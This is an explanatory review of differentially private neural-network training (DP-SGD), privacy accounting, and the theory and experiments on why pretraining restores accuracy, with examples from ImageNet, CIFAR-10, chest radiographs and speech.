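# Pretraining as a remedy for the accuracy loss of differentially private training: ImageNet, chest radiographs and clinical speech

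## Differentially private training and what it costs in accuracy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any single record from a set of records about people would barely change the probability of any result computed from the set. This matters for neural networks because a trained network can reveal its training data. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites attacks that recovered passages of training text from a large language model and reconstructed training images from an image classifier. A hospital that trains a network on its patients' radiographs and then shares the network runs the same kind of risk.

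Differentially private training lowers accuracy. The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), adds random noise at every training step, and a network trained from scratch (from random weights) often learns little because of that noise. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy from scratch under a moderate privacy guarantee. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same architecture reaches 76.8% without privacy.

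Pretraining, which means training on a separate dataset first so that private training starts from useful weights, recovers much of the lost accuracy. Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, cite a benchmark in which models describe table entries in words. Private training lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text, by 41.5 points without pretraining and 6.3 points with it. Photographs and web text are easy to find in bulk, but clinical records often resemble neither. The main uncertainty for a hospital is how much pretraining still helps despite that difference.

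### What the guarantee allows

Let M be a randomized procedure, such as a whole training run with its random choices. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible outputs, here any set of trained networks. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) uses (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which relaxes an older definition that has no δ. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy.

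At ε = 1, any outcome is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely with a given record as without it, apart from the slack δ. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,980. If δ = 0, an attacker who thinks it 50% likely that a certain record was in the training data can raise that belief to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) by examining the trained network. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives this ceiling, and *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) also gives it. The ceiling is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7% at ε = 1 but 97% at ε = 8, so the formula by itself rules out very little at ε = 8.

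Real attackers probably do much worse than the ceiling set by ε. The definition assumes an adversary who knows every other record and has only one yes-or-no question left to answer, while someone trying to reconstruct an image knows far less and has to recover much more information. Ponomareva and colleagues cite experiments in which training with ε in the hundreds or thousands still made reconstruction attacks less effective. They rate ε ≤ 1 as a strong formal guarantee, ε ≤ 10 as reasonable for many applications and anything higher as weak. Much of the research on private training reports results at ε = 8, where the case for safety rests partly on the proof and partly on such experiments.

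The other number, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that break the ε bound. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of outright exposure, so a training set of n records would have δn exposed on average. The convention is therefore to keep δ well below 1/n. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) uses δ = 6 × 10⁻⁶ for chest radiograph collections with 12,000 to 137,902 training images. That makes δn about 0.07 for the smallest collection and 0.83, not far below 1, for the largest. With Gaussian noise, however, when the stated ε does not hold, a somewhat larger one does, and no record is exposed outright.

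The definition doesn't specify what counts as a record. Most software treats each training example as one, which for radiographs means one image, but patients tend to care about everything the hospital holds on them. CheXpert, a widely used chest X-ray collection, has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*), or about 3.5 images per patient. An image-level guarantee of (ε, δ) implies a guarantee of (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for a patient with k images. For a patient with three images, ε = 1 and δ = 6 × 10⁻⁶ become ε = 3 and δ ≈ 0.0004, which still gives some protection. If ε is 8 instead, the converted δ exceeds 1 and the conversion guarantees nothing. A direct patient-level guarantee requires sampling and clipping all of a patient's images together. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, who protect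 single radiographs, leave that to future work.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps. In each step, the software computes a gradient from a batch of examples. The gradient has one number per trained weight and gives the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, so the software moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The algorithm of Abadi and colleagues changes this step as follows.

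1. Sample a batch. Each record enters with the same small probability q, independently of the others, so a batch holds B records on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length (its norm) exceeds a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C. With C = 4, a gradient of norm 10 shrinks to 40% of its size and keeps its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
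5. Add Gaussian noise to the sum, with an independent random number of standard deviation σC for each trained weight. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B and update the weights with the result.

In symbols, with gᵢ for the gradient of record i, η for the step size and ξ for a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers,

w ← w − η · (1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC·ξ ].

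The privacy proof depends on clipping because a neural network's gradients have no known upper limit. Without clipping, one unusual record could change the sum by any amount, and no fixed quantity of noise would hide it. After clipping, one record changes the sum by at most C, and noise proportional to C masks the change. Abadi and colleagues point out that adding noise only to the finished weights of a normally trained model would ruin it. Nobody has a useful bound on how much those weights depend on one record, so the noise would have to be set for the worst case.

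Clipping shrinks the largest gradients most, so the average no longer points in exactly the same direction as the true gradient. It also requires a separate gradient for each example, which takes longer to compute. In the radiograph study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, a pass through the data took about twice as long with private training as with ordinary training.

Batch normalization, a common component of image networks, does not work with differentially private training. It rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance over the current batch, so every record's gradient depends on the other records. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) explains that removing one patient's image would then alter all the clipped gradients at once, so the limit on one record's influence no longer holds. Layer, group and instance normalization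 avoid this problem because they compute their statistics within a single example. Group normalization is the most common choice among medical studies that report one, according to the review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025). ConvNeXt, the image network in the radiograph study, contains no batch normalization.

### How the budget limits the number of steps

Every training step uses the sensitive records and so adds to the privacy loss. A privacy accountant is a numerical procedure that adds up this loss and returns the ε reached so far for a chosen δ. Its inputs are the noise multiplier σ, the sampling probability q and the number of steps T. C is not an input because the noise scales with C.

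Adding the per-step ε values gives a valid but very pessimistic bound. The accountant of Abadi and colleagues tracks the distribution of the privacy loss more closely. With q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier general theorem. This improvement comes entirely from a better proof, which is why Mokhtari and colleagues ask researchers to name their accountant when they compare results.

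Training has to stop once the privacy loss reaches the budget. Adding more noise allows more steps but makes each one less informative. Small datasets fare worst, because a batch of a given size is a larger share of the data, so each record is used more often. At ε ≤ 1 and an average batch of roughly 128, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues could take about 3,800 steps at σ = 2.9 on their smallest collection (12,000 training images) and about 39,000 steps at σ = 1.06 on their largest (137,902).

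A common mismatch between sampling and privacy accounting makes published budgets look slightly better than they are. The accounting usually assumes that each record enters each batch independently (Poisson sampling), while much training software shuffles the data and cuts it into batches of equal size. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) treats the two methods separately because they amplify privacy differently. Ponomareva and colleagues call it technically incorrect to shuffle and then report the Poisson figure, and trace the practice back to the 2016 experiments. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) finds that a more constrained scheme than Poisson sampling gives stronger privacy in realistic settings. Correcting the sampling seems to have little effect on accuracy. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*,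 Tramèr and Boneh (2020) repeated their runs with correct sampling and got the same results.

The second habit is to try many settings on the sensitive data and report the privacy budget of only the best run. Each trial also uses the records, which adds to the privacy loss. Tramèr and Boneh, and De and colleagues, acknowledge that they leave out this added loss.

### Noise against signal

After the division by B, the noise DP-SGD adds to each trained weight has standard deviation σC/B, so over d trained weights the noise vector has a norm of about σC√d/B. The useful part of the update is an average of vectors of norm at most C, so its norm is also at most C. Training more weights therefore increases the noise without raising the limit on the signal.

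The number of weights to train is partly a choice. An image classifier has a large backbone, which turns the image into a list of features, and a small head, the final layer, which turns those features into predictions. The ConvNeXt-Small network in the radiograph study has 49.5 million parameters, but its head, which maps 768 features to five findings, has only 3,845. Researchers can continue training all of a pretrained network on the sensitive data (full fine-tuning), or freeze the backbone and train only the head (head-only training). They can also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. In this network, LoRA trains 2,169,605 parameters, including the head.

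The table gives the norm of the noise for an easy case, with B = 1,000 and σ = 1, and for the setting Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used on CheXpert at ε ≤ 1, with B = 128 and σ = 1.123.

| What trains | Trained parameters | Noise norm, B = 1,000, σ = 1 | Noise norm, CheXpert setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 49.5 million | 7.0C | 62C |
| LoRA and head | 2,169,605 | 1.5C | 13C |
| Head only | 3,845 | 0.06C | 0.5C |

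In the easy case, the noise across the whole network is at least seven times as long as the signal, but on the head it can be as little as a sixteenth of the signal's length. On CheXpert, the noise across the whole network is at least 62 times as long as the signal. The network can still learn because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and largely cancels over thousands of steps, while a consistent signal adds up. For the same reason, researchers dispute whether the number of parameters drives the loss of accuracy.

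Abadi and colleagues also prove that a σ proportional to q√(T·log(1/δ))/ε is enough for a given budget, within a certain range of budgets. Since q = B/N for a dataset of N records, substituting this into the noise norm gives something proportional to

C·√(d·T·log(1/δ)) / (N·ε).

The batch size drops out, although in practice larger batches still help because the approximation breaks down for small ones. Doubling the number of patients halves the noise, but hospitals can rarely do that. Pretraining acts on the other terms, because a network that already has useful features can reach its best accuracy in fewer steps and with most of its weights frozen.

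### Why pretraining leaves the budget untouched

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one sensitive record. If the starting weights come from other data, they are the same in both cases and reveal nothing about that record. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting point fixed without reference to the sensitive data, and the privacy accountant counts only the steps that read those data. The same reasoning applies to a frozen backbone, which performs a fixed calculation on each image separately. Tramèr and Boneh make this point about hand-designed image features, noting that DP-SGD protects the gradients regardless of how each example is processed beforehand, as long as it is processed independently of the others. Rescaling the images by their average over the whole private dataset would require adding noise to that average, because it depends on every patient.

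The argument fails if the pretraining data include any of the sensitive records. It also covers only the records used in private fine-tuning, the DP-SGD training on the sensitive data. People whose data were used in pretraining get no protection from it, which matters little for stock photographs but more for patient data. Generic pretraining uses data unrelated to the clinical task, such as web photographs. In-domain pretraining uses the same type of data as the target, such as other hospitals' chest radiographs, so it tends to leave the patients in the pretraining data unprotected. Its advantage is a smaller domain mismatch, the difference between pretraining and target data in modality, population, language, disease or task.

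Medical studies usually measure the performance lost to private training with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of plain accuracy. For a given finding, AUROC is the probability, in percent, that the network scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect ranking. Accuracy can mislead when a finding is rare. If a condition is present in 5% of images, a network that gives every image the same low score never reports it and is right 95% of the time, but its AUROC is 50. Studies with several findings average the AUROC over them and give differences in points.

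## Theories of why private training from scratch fails

Pretraining helps non-private training too, but far less. In the table-description benchmark that Ganesh and colleagues cite, it adds 3.73 BLEU points without privacy and 38.94 at ε = 8. The usual explanation for pretraining's benefit is transfer learning, in which a network reuses on one dataset what it learned on another. Transfer learning alone doesn't explain why the gain is about ten times larger under privacy, so pretraining probably also repairs some of the damage DP-SGD does.

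Theorists have variously attributed the accuracy loss of private training from scratch to the early steps of training, the number of trained weights, and the weakness of the useful patterns in the data. Their proofs cover simplified problems, and other researchers dispute parts of each explanation.

### Choosing a basin, then descending

Training lowers a loss, a measure of the network's error on the data. The loss across all possible weights forms a landscape, and a basin is a region of it that slopes down to a low point. Ganesh and colleagues propose that training first has to pick a good basin and then descends to its bottom. At a random starting point the gradient is only slightly biased towards the better basins, so the noise in DP-SGD can easily send the network into a worse one. Inside a basin the problem is roughly convex, meaning that every downhill path leads to the same lowest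 value, and DP-SGD works much better on such problems.

Training without noise on even a few public examples can bring a model to the right basin of the loss landscape. Private data are better for finding the basin's lowest point, because the public examples may be too few or too unlike the private data.

The idea draws on results about private selection, because choosing among many basins is a selection problem. Suppose someone has d biased coins and wants to find the k coins that land heads most often. Without privacy, a number of flips per coin proportional to log d is enough, whatever k is. With differential privacy, the number must grow at least in proportion to √k · log d.

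To turn the picture into a proof, Ganesh and colleagues use mean estimation. The data are n points in p dimensions, each at most a distance of 1 from the origin, and the task is to estimate the mean of the distribution they come from. The loss is half the squared distance between the estimate and a data point. On the hardest distributions, every method exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least the following amounts, up to constant factors:

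- without privacy: 1/n
- with (ε, δ)-differential privacy: p/(ε²n²) + 1/n

The first amount does not depend on the number of dimensions, p. Privacy adds a term proportional to p because noise has to be added to every dimension.

### A problem that needs both kinds of data

The first separation theorem (Theorem 2.1) concerns a constructed problem with two blocks of weights, θ₁ with p⁴ weights and θ₂ with p weights. Its loss is

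ℓ₁(θ₁) + p · q(θ₁) · ℓ₂(θ₂),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are mean-estimation losses and q is a switch. The switch is 0 at the starting point and reaches 1 only when θ₁ enters a region that contains the solution of the first problem. This region plays the part of the good basin. Until θ₁ gets close to it, changing θ₂ has no effect on the loss.

Ganesh and colleagues consider a setting with p public records and p² private records from the same distribution, with ε = 1. They prove that any method with access to only one of the two sets has an excess loss above a fixed constant on some distribution, however large p is. Running ordinary gradient descent on the public records and then DP-SGD on the private ones reduces the excess loss to about 1/p, up to logarithmic factors.

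With p = 10 there are 10 public records, 100 private records and 10,000 + 10 weights. The table puts these numbers into the two mean-estimation bounds and ignores constants. The second block counts ten times as much because the loss multiplies it by p.

| Records used | Excess loss, first block | Excess loss, second block |
|---|---|---|
| 10 public | 1/10 = 0.1 | 10 × 1/10 = 1 |
| 100 private, ε = 1 | 10,000/100² + 1/100 ≈ 1 | switch stays off |
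| 10 public, then 100 private | 0.1 | 10 × (10/100² + 1/100) = 0.11 |

Ten public records are enough to train the 10,000-weight block θ₁, because the non-private bound does not depend on dimension, but they are too few for the second block, θ₂. Training on the private records alone fails at θ₁. Using both sets gives an excess loss of about 0.21. A single gradient step on the public records moves θ₁ to their average, which lies inside the target region, and leaves θ₂ unchanged because the switch is off. DP-SGD then has only ten weights left to learn. The construction sets the scale of θ₂ so small that these private steps barely change θ₁.

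The word "necessary" in the paper's title overstates the theorem, because with more data, either the public or the private set would work alone. Ganesh and colleagues say that p² public records (100 here) or p⁵ private records (100,000) would be enough, and they suggest reading the theorem as a large saving in private data. Their own lower bound suggests a smaller saving. Its term 10,000/n² falls to 0.1 at about n = 316, so in this example pretraining replaces roughly two-thirds of the private records.

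They also prove a version of the theorem for a convex loss, with the weights confined to a bounded region. A convex loss has no separate basins, so the separation does not depend on the choice of basin. The constructions share a large block of weights that is easy to learn only without noise.

Theorem 2.2 covers pretraining data that differ from the private data, which is the usual situation for a hospital. Public data alone fail here, however large the public set, because they carry no information about the second block. Pretraining followed by DP-SGD again reaches about 1/p. However, the public and private records differ only in the second block, and the first block, which determines the basin, has the same distribution in both. The theorem therefore covers cases where pretraining on public data leads to the right basin and only the details within it are wrong. Whether pretraining on web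 photographs leads to the right basin for chest radiographs is an empirical question.

### Experiments on the early steps

Ganesh and colleagues tested the two-phase hypothesis on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They treated 2,000 images as public and 58,000 as private, and ran 200 epochs (passes through the data) on the public images before the private training, after it, or split between the two. Accuracy was highest when all 200 came first, with little further gain beyond about 100. The result was the same with 30 epochs on 20,000 images from CINIC-10, a separate collection with the same ten classes. This fits the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. For example, many passes over only 2,000 images at the end of training may pull the network towards those images.

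A second test kept all the data private and changed only the timing of the noise. One network received less noise in its first epoch and the other in its last, with the same total privacy budget. At ε = 8 the first reached 54.0% accuracy and the second 52.0%. The gap was 1.6 points at ε = 3 and 0.4 points at ε = 1, hardly larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.3 points on each figure. The direction of the gap is still informative, because in convex problems reducing the noise at the end helps more. Its small size suggests that reducing early noise within a fixed budget recovers only a little of the accuracy that pretraining recovers.

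The third test used speech recognition. Ganesh and colleagues trained three copies of a network called ConformerM on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech:

- a reference model, trained without privacy on all the data for 100,000 steps
- a private model, trained from scratch on 90% of the data for 20,000 steps
- a pretrained model, trained without privacy on the other 10% for 10,000 steps and then privately on the 90% for 1,000 steps

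Both private runs had ε = 9.8. The researchers then mixed the three sets of weights in varying proportions and computed the loss of each mixture. The loss stayed low between the reference and the pretrained model, so the two appear to share a basin. A ridge of higher loss separated the reference from the model trained from scratch. The distance from the reference weights was 671 for the pretrained model and 1,738 for the model trained from scratch.

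Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Inference and Interference*, challenge the hypothesis that the early phase of training decides the outcome. They split training on CIFAR-10 into an early and a late phase and tested every combination of ordinary SGD and DP-SGD. The late phase determined the final loss. Runs that ended with ordinary SGD reached similarly low losses whichever method they started with. When a run switched from ordinary SGD to DP-SGD, its loss rose to about the level of a fully private run. This held for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and for a small network with about 50,000.

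Their work also weakens the LibriSpeech result. Two ordinary SGD runs from different random starts reached equally low loss but still had a ridge between them, so a ridge does not show that one model is worse. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports the same for text classifiers trained without privacy, where changing the data order or the random head was enough to reach a different basin. It also links the basin to how a classifier behaves on data unlike its training set, so the choice of basin may still matter. The LibriSpeech comparison would need a second non-private model, trained from another random start, to show that privacy caused the ridge. The distances are also hard to interpret, because the scratch model took 20 times as many noisy steps and noise moves the weights in any basin.

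The two groups' findings are partly compatible. Watson and colleagues ran ordinary SGD on the entire training set in the late phase, which a private procedure cannot do. Ganesh and colleagues had only a small or mismatched public set to use late in training, and they predict that such data help least there. The swap does refute the idea that a good basin is enough. The run that began with ordinary SGD and continued with DP-SGD closely resembles pretraining followed by private fine-tuning, and it lost its early lead. Pretraining therefore probably helps most when the private phase is short, as it was for the pretrained speech model (1,000 steps).

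Watson and colleagues also tested clipping and noise separately. With the settings for ε = 1 (σ = 2.4, C = 1), a ResNet-18 trained with noise but no clipping reached the same final accuracy as with ordinary SGD. Clipping without noise lowered accuracy considerably. Their explanation is that noise pushes the weights off the floor of a loss basin, where the gradients then grow and bring the weights back, and that clipping limits this correction. They also bound how far clipping can turn the update away from the true direction, based on how much the gradients of individual examples disagree relative to the length of their average.

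### Does the number of weights matter?

The private mean-estimation bound grows with dimension, and so do the standard results for convex losses in general. For the hardest problems, the excess loss of even the best private method is proportional to

G · K · √(d · log(1/δ)) / (n · ε),

where d is the number of weights, G is the greatest possible length of a gradient and K is the diameter of the region in which the weights may lie. Four times as many weights then mean twice the excess loss. This agrees with the noise norm of DP-SGD, which also grows with √d, and it led many researchers to expect large networks to do worse under privacy. Yet pretrained networks with millions of weights lose little accuracy in private fine-tuning, and larger ones often do better.

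Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, explain this by asking how many directions the gradients really use. They describe a loss by a series of numbers G₀ ≥ G₁ ≥ G₂ and so on. G_k is the greatest length a gradient can still have after one removes the part of it that lies in the k most important directions. G₀ is the ordinary limit G. If G_k shrinks at least as fast as k^(−c) for some c above 1/2, the excess training loss of DP-SGD is at most proportional to

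(√log(1/δ) / (ε · n))^(2c/(1 + 2c)),

and d no longer appears. With c = 1 the exponent is 2/3, so eight times as many records cut the bound to a quarter. On new data the bound has one more term, proportional to 1/√n, which ordinary training has as well. The number of training steps in the theorem still grows with d.

The proof divides the space of weights into parts of increasing size and relies on DP-SGD spreading its noise evenly over all directions. The small parts, which hold the strong gradients, therefore receive little noise in total. The large parts receive a lot, but the loss hardly changes there, so the noise does little harm.

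Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in a real network. They fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences at ε = 8, training about 7 million of its weights. Accuracy was about 90%, compared with 92% without privacy. They collected the gradients from 2,000 updates and found the directions in which these varied most. They then repeated the private training with each averaged gradient restricted to the top directions, but still added noise to all 7 million weights. With 100 directions, the network recovered its original accuracy.

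The experiment supports the idea better than it supports the theorem, which covers only convex losses. The strength of the measured directions fell roughly as k^(−0.6), but the theorem's condition concerns the decay of G_k, which bounds everything that remains after k directions. This remainder shrinks more slowly than the individual strengths do. Li and colleagues say that they have not fully validated the condition.

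The evidence also comes only from fine-tuning. If gradients spread over many more directions in training from scratch, pretraining would help by narrowing the problem, as it does in an example constructed by Ganesh and colleagues, where only 10 of 10,010 weights remain to be learned. But Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gradients of image networks also settled into a small subspace, so narrow gradients may not be special to pretrained models. The direct evidence that size hurts training from scratch comes from pruning, which removes the weights of smallest magnitude. Watson and colleagues found that pruning raised the accuracy of a privately trained ResNet-18 by around 23 points at ε = 1, but this version chose the weights using the private images without protection, which breaks the privacy guarantee. Choosing them with a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, also helped and keeps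 the guarantee intact.

Dimension seems to matter much less after pretraining than when a network starts from random weights. No theorem yet explains this difference for real networks.

### Signal and noise in the data

*Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2025) models the data instead of the loss landscape. Each example has two patches. One holds a signal that depends on the class, such as the wheel in a photograph of a car, and the other holds random noise unrelated to the class, such as the background. This noise is part of the image and separate from the noise that DP-SGD adds. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal divided by the length of the noise in the image.

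The two-layer network applies the same filters to both patches. Its activation function is max(0, r)^q, where r is a filter's response and q is above 2, so a filter that responds weakly also learns slowly. During training, each filter becomes a mixture of its random start, the signal, the noise patches of individual training examples and the accumulated privacy noise. A network that learns mostly the signal does well on new examples, while one that learns the noise patches memorizes its training set and fails on new data, even if its training loss is small.

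Ding and colleagues prove that private training picks up the signal if

min{SNR · n · ε, SNR^q · n} ≥ 1,

up to constants and logarithms. The second term is the condition for ordinary training, and the first is the extra condition that privacy imposes. They conclude that private learning needs a stronger signal, which would explain why better features help it so much.

Realistic numbers weaken this conclusion. With n = 10,000, ε = 1 and q = 3, the private term requires an SNR of at least 0.0001, while the ordinary term requires at least 0.046. The ordinary requirement is more than 400 times stricter, so any dataset that meets it also meets the private one. The private requirement would be stricter only if ε were below about 0.002, but Ding and colleagues assume that ε is at least 1/√n, which is 0.01 here. In general, the private requirement is stricter only when ε is below n^(1/q − 1), which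 is always smaller than 1/√n for q above 2. Ignoring hidden constants and logarithms, the private term therefore never determines the required SNR within the range of ε that the theorem covers.

The simulations do show an effect of privacy. At an SNR of 0.6, the private network learned the signal about as well as the ordinary one for ε = 5 and ε = 1, but at ε = 0.2 it memorized noise about as strongly as it learned the signal. Raising the SNR to 3 restored normal learning. According to the formula, an SNR of 0.6 should be too low at ε = 0.2 only if the training set has about eight examples or fewer, so the effect must come from constants or other details that the formula omits.

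A very similar model can also give the opposite result. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, study a two-layer network with a slightly different activation function, which becomes linear above a small threshold. They prove that for a certain range of signal strengths, ordinary gradient descent memorizes noise and misclassifies at least 11% of new examples, while gradient descent with added noise and early stopping misclassifies at most 1%. The added noise pushes some filters over the threshold, where they learn the signal faster. In their noisiest simulation, the private method reached 95% accuracy, compared with 75% for ordinary gradient descent.

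Shi and colleagues deliberately looked for a case where privacy helps, and they present it as proof that such cases exist. The privacy in their simulation is also weak, since by their privacy lemma, noise of the size they used gives ε ≈ 42 after 100 steps at δ = 10⁻⁵. Still, a small change of activation function and settings reverses the predicted effect of privacy, so neither result is a safe guide to a deep network trained on radiographs.

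### Clipping and domain mismatch in newer theory

Most of these proofs leave out clipping. The mean-estimation problems of Ganesh and colleagues don't need it because their data are bounded, and the theory of Li and colleagues assumes a limit on the gradients. Ding and colleagues and Shi and colleagues add noise to unclipped gradients. As a result, the privacy guarantee of Ding and colleagues holds only with high probability over data from their assumed model, whereas DP-SGD protects any dataset. Leaving out clipping is a serious omission because it did more harm than noise in the tests by Watson and colleagues.

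Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, include clipping. Their network also has two layers, but it uses ReLU, the common activation function max(0, r). They define the feature-to-noise ratio as the length of a class's characteristic feature divided by the standard deviation of the noise that DP-SGD adds to each weight. Their upper bound on the loss for new data has three parts:

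- an error left over from the starting weights, which shrinks exponentially with the number of training steps
- an error from the limited size of the training set, proportional to 1/√n
- a privacy error, inversely proportional to the feature-to-noise ratio

Stronger clipping makes the first part of the error shrink more slowly and makes the second part, the privacy error, larger. The privacy error grows with the square root of the number of steps, because a fixed privacy budget requires more noise per step in a longer run. The privacy error is also larger for rare classes. With 100 training images of the digit 5 and 3,000 of every other digit, a network trained at ε = 3 recognized 71% of the fives, compared with 97% when it had 3,000 of them. Rare clinical findings may be affected in the same way.

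Under this bound, pretraining helps because good starting weights make the first error small, so the network needs fewer steps and accumulates less privacy error. Unlike the two-phase hypothesis, this explanation does not require separate basins.

Xu and Chen also let the pretraining data differ from the private data. In their model, the class features of the private data are those of the pretraining data rotated by an angle θ, so the two sets match at 0°. At 90°, the first class has the feature that the pretrained network learned for the second, so the network starts out confidently wrong. They prove that the starting error in the bound grows with θ and note that pretraining can do worse than training from scratch if this error exceeds that of random weights.

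The proof shows only that an upper bound on the loss rises, not that the loss itself rises. The angle appears only in the first error, which vanishes with enough steps. In this model, a mismatch therefore requires more steps, which in turn require more noise for the same privacy guarantee. Xu and Chen assume a simple form for the pretrained weights instead of deriving them from training. Their theory covers only two-layer networks, and they leave modern architectures such as transformers to future work. Theory from 2025 and 2026 now covers clipping and one kind of mismatch, but it does not extend to deep networks.

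They tested the prediction by pretraining networks on upright CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuning them privately on rotated ones.

| Rotation | ResNet-18 | Small convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 91% | 70% |
| 22.5° | 66% | 59% |
| 45° | 43% | 51% |
| 67.5° | 37% | 49% |

The larger network gained the most from matching pretraining data and lost the most from mismatched data. At ε = 3, a convolutional network that Xu and Chen trained from scratch reached 58% on upright images, higher than the small pretrained network's accuracy on images rotated by 45° or 67.5°. The comparison is loose because the network trained from scratch had the full training set, while the fine-tuned networks learned from part of the much smaller test set. The test did not include a network trained from scratch on the same rotated images, so it cannot show that mismatched pretraining was worse than none. It also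 did not include fine-tuning without privacy, so it cannot show how much of the 54-point drop would have occurred anyway.

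## Benchmark experiments on private training from scratch

Most experiments on private training from scratch use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both consist of everyday photographs, which rarely need protection, but experiments on them show clearly how much accuracy private training loses. A good 40-layer network trained without privacy gets above 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

In 2020 the best private network trained on CIFAR-10 pixels had reached 66.2% accuracy at ε = 7.53. Tramèr and Boneh got 67.0% at ε = 3, a much stronger guarantee, by training a linear classifier on untrained image features. They concluded that private training from scratch fails largely because the network has to learn its features under noise.

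### Fixed features and a linear classifier

The features come from a ScatterNet, a fixed sequence of image filters. The filters are wavelets, small wave-shaped patterns at several scales and eight angles, which respond to edges and textures. The ScatterNet applies them to the image, keeps the magnitude of each response, filters the result again and averages it over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. The averaging keeps the features nearly constant when an object shifts or turns slightly. The ScatterNet turns the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into 15,552 features. Computing them uses none of the privacy budget because the filters are fixed in advance, not learned from the private images.

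The classifier then scores each of the ten classes by a weighted sum of the features, and DP-SGD trains only these 155,000 or so weights. One preparatory step also uses the private data, rescaling the features by their mean and variance over the training set. Tramèr and Boneh add noise to those statistics and include the resulting privacy loss in ε. In a test without noise, rescaling raised the linear model's accuracy after 20 epochs from 58.0% to 70.7%.

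A small convolutional network on the same features did slightly better than the linear model, reaching 69.3% at ε = 3. Tramèr and Boneh also retrained the earlier pixel-based network at ε = 3, with a similar search over settings, and it reached 59.2%. Even the worst setting they tried for the linear model gave 59.5%.

Without privacy the order reverses, with the pixel-based network reaching 80.0% and the linear model 71.1%. Privacy at ε = 3 therefore lowers accuracy by about 21 points for the network, which learns its own features, and by about 4 points for the linear model, whose features are fixed.

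### Why good features help

Tramèr and Boneh attribute the difference to the learning rate, the size of each training step. DP-SGD works best with a learning rate about ten times lower than in training without noise, because the noise averages out over many small steps. But the privacy budget limits the number of steps, so a private model has to make fast progress with small steps.

They tested this by training each model at a low and a high learning rate, with and without noise. At the high rate, every model learned fast without noise and did far worse with it. At the low rate, noise barely changed the training curves. The models differed in how fast they learned at the low rate, even without noise, and those with fixed features learned much faster. On this account, noise does most of its damage indirectly, by ruling out the large steps that a network needs to learn features from pixels.

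All of these runs clipped the gradients, so the comparison isolates the effect of noise. It doesn't test the finding of Watson and colleagues that clipping does more harm.

The results also suggest that private training does not fail simply because large networks have too many weights. On two easier benchmarks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), the linear model, with about 40,000 weights, was more accurate than the pixel-based network, with 26,000. It reached 98.7% against 98.1% on MNIST at ε = 2.93, and 89.5% against 86.1% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 2.7.

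On CIFAR-10 the pixel-based network was larger, with 551,000 weights, so Tramèr and Boneh cut it to 168,000. That reduces the length of the noise vector by about 45%, but accuracy rose only from 59.2% to 60.7%. Replacing the pixels with ScatterNet features, in a linear model of about the same size, added another 6.3 points. The number of weights seems to have a small effect in these experiments.

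### Ten times more private data

The other way to beat fixed features is to train on more private data, which requires less noise for the same privacy budget. Tramèr and Boneh added 500,000 images from the Tiny Images web collection to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and trained on subsets of 10,000 to 550,000 images at ε = 3. The network trained on pixels needed about ten times the original data to overtake the models with ScatterNet features. The best runs on the larger sets took more steps at higher learning rates, as expected from the learning-rate explanation.

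The extra images only approximate additional CIFAR-10 data. Their labels came from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, so they carry some information about the private images, and the true privacy guarantee is slightly weaker than stated. The images also differ somewhat in distribution, although adding them did not lower accuracy in non-private training. The factor of ten is therefore approximate, and it applies to one small network and one privacy budget.

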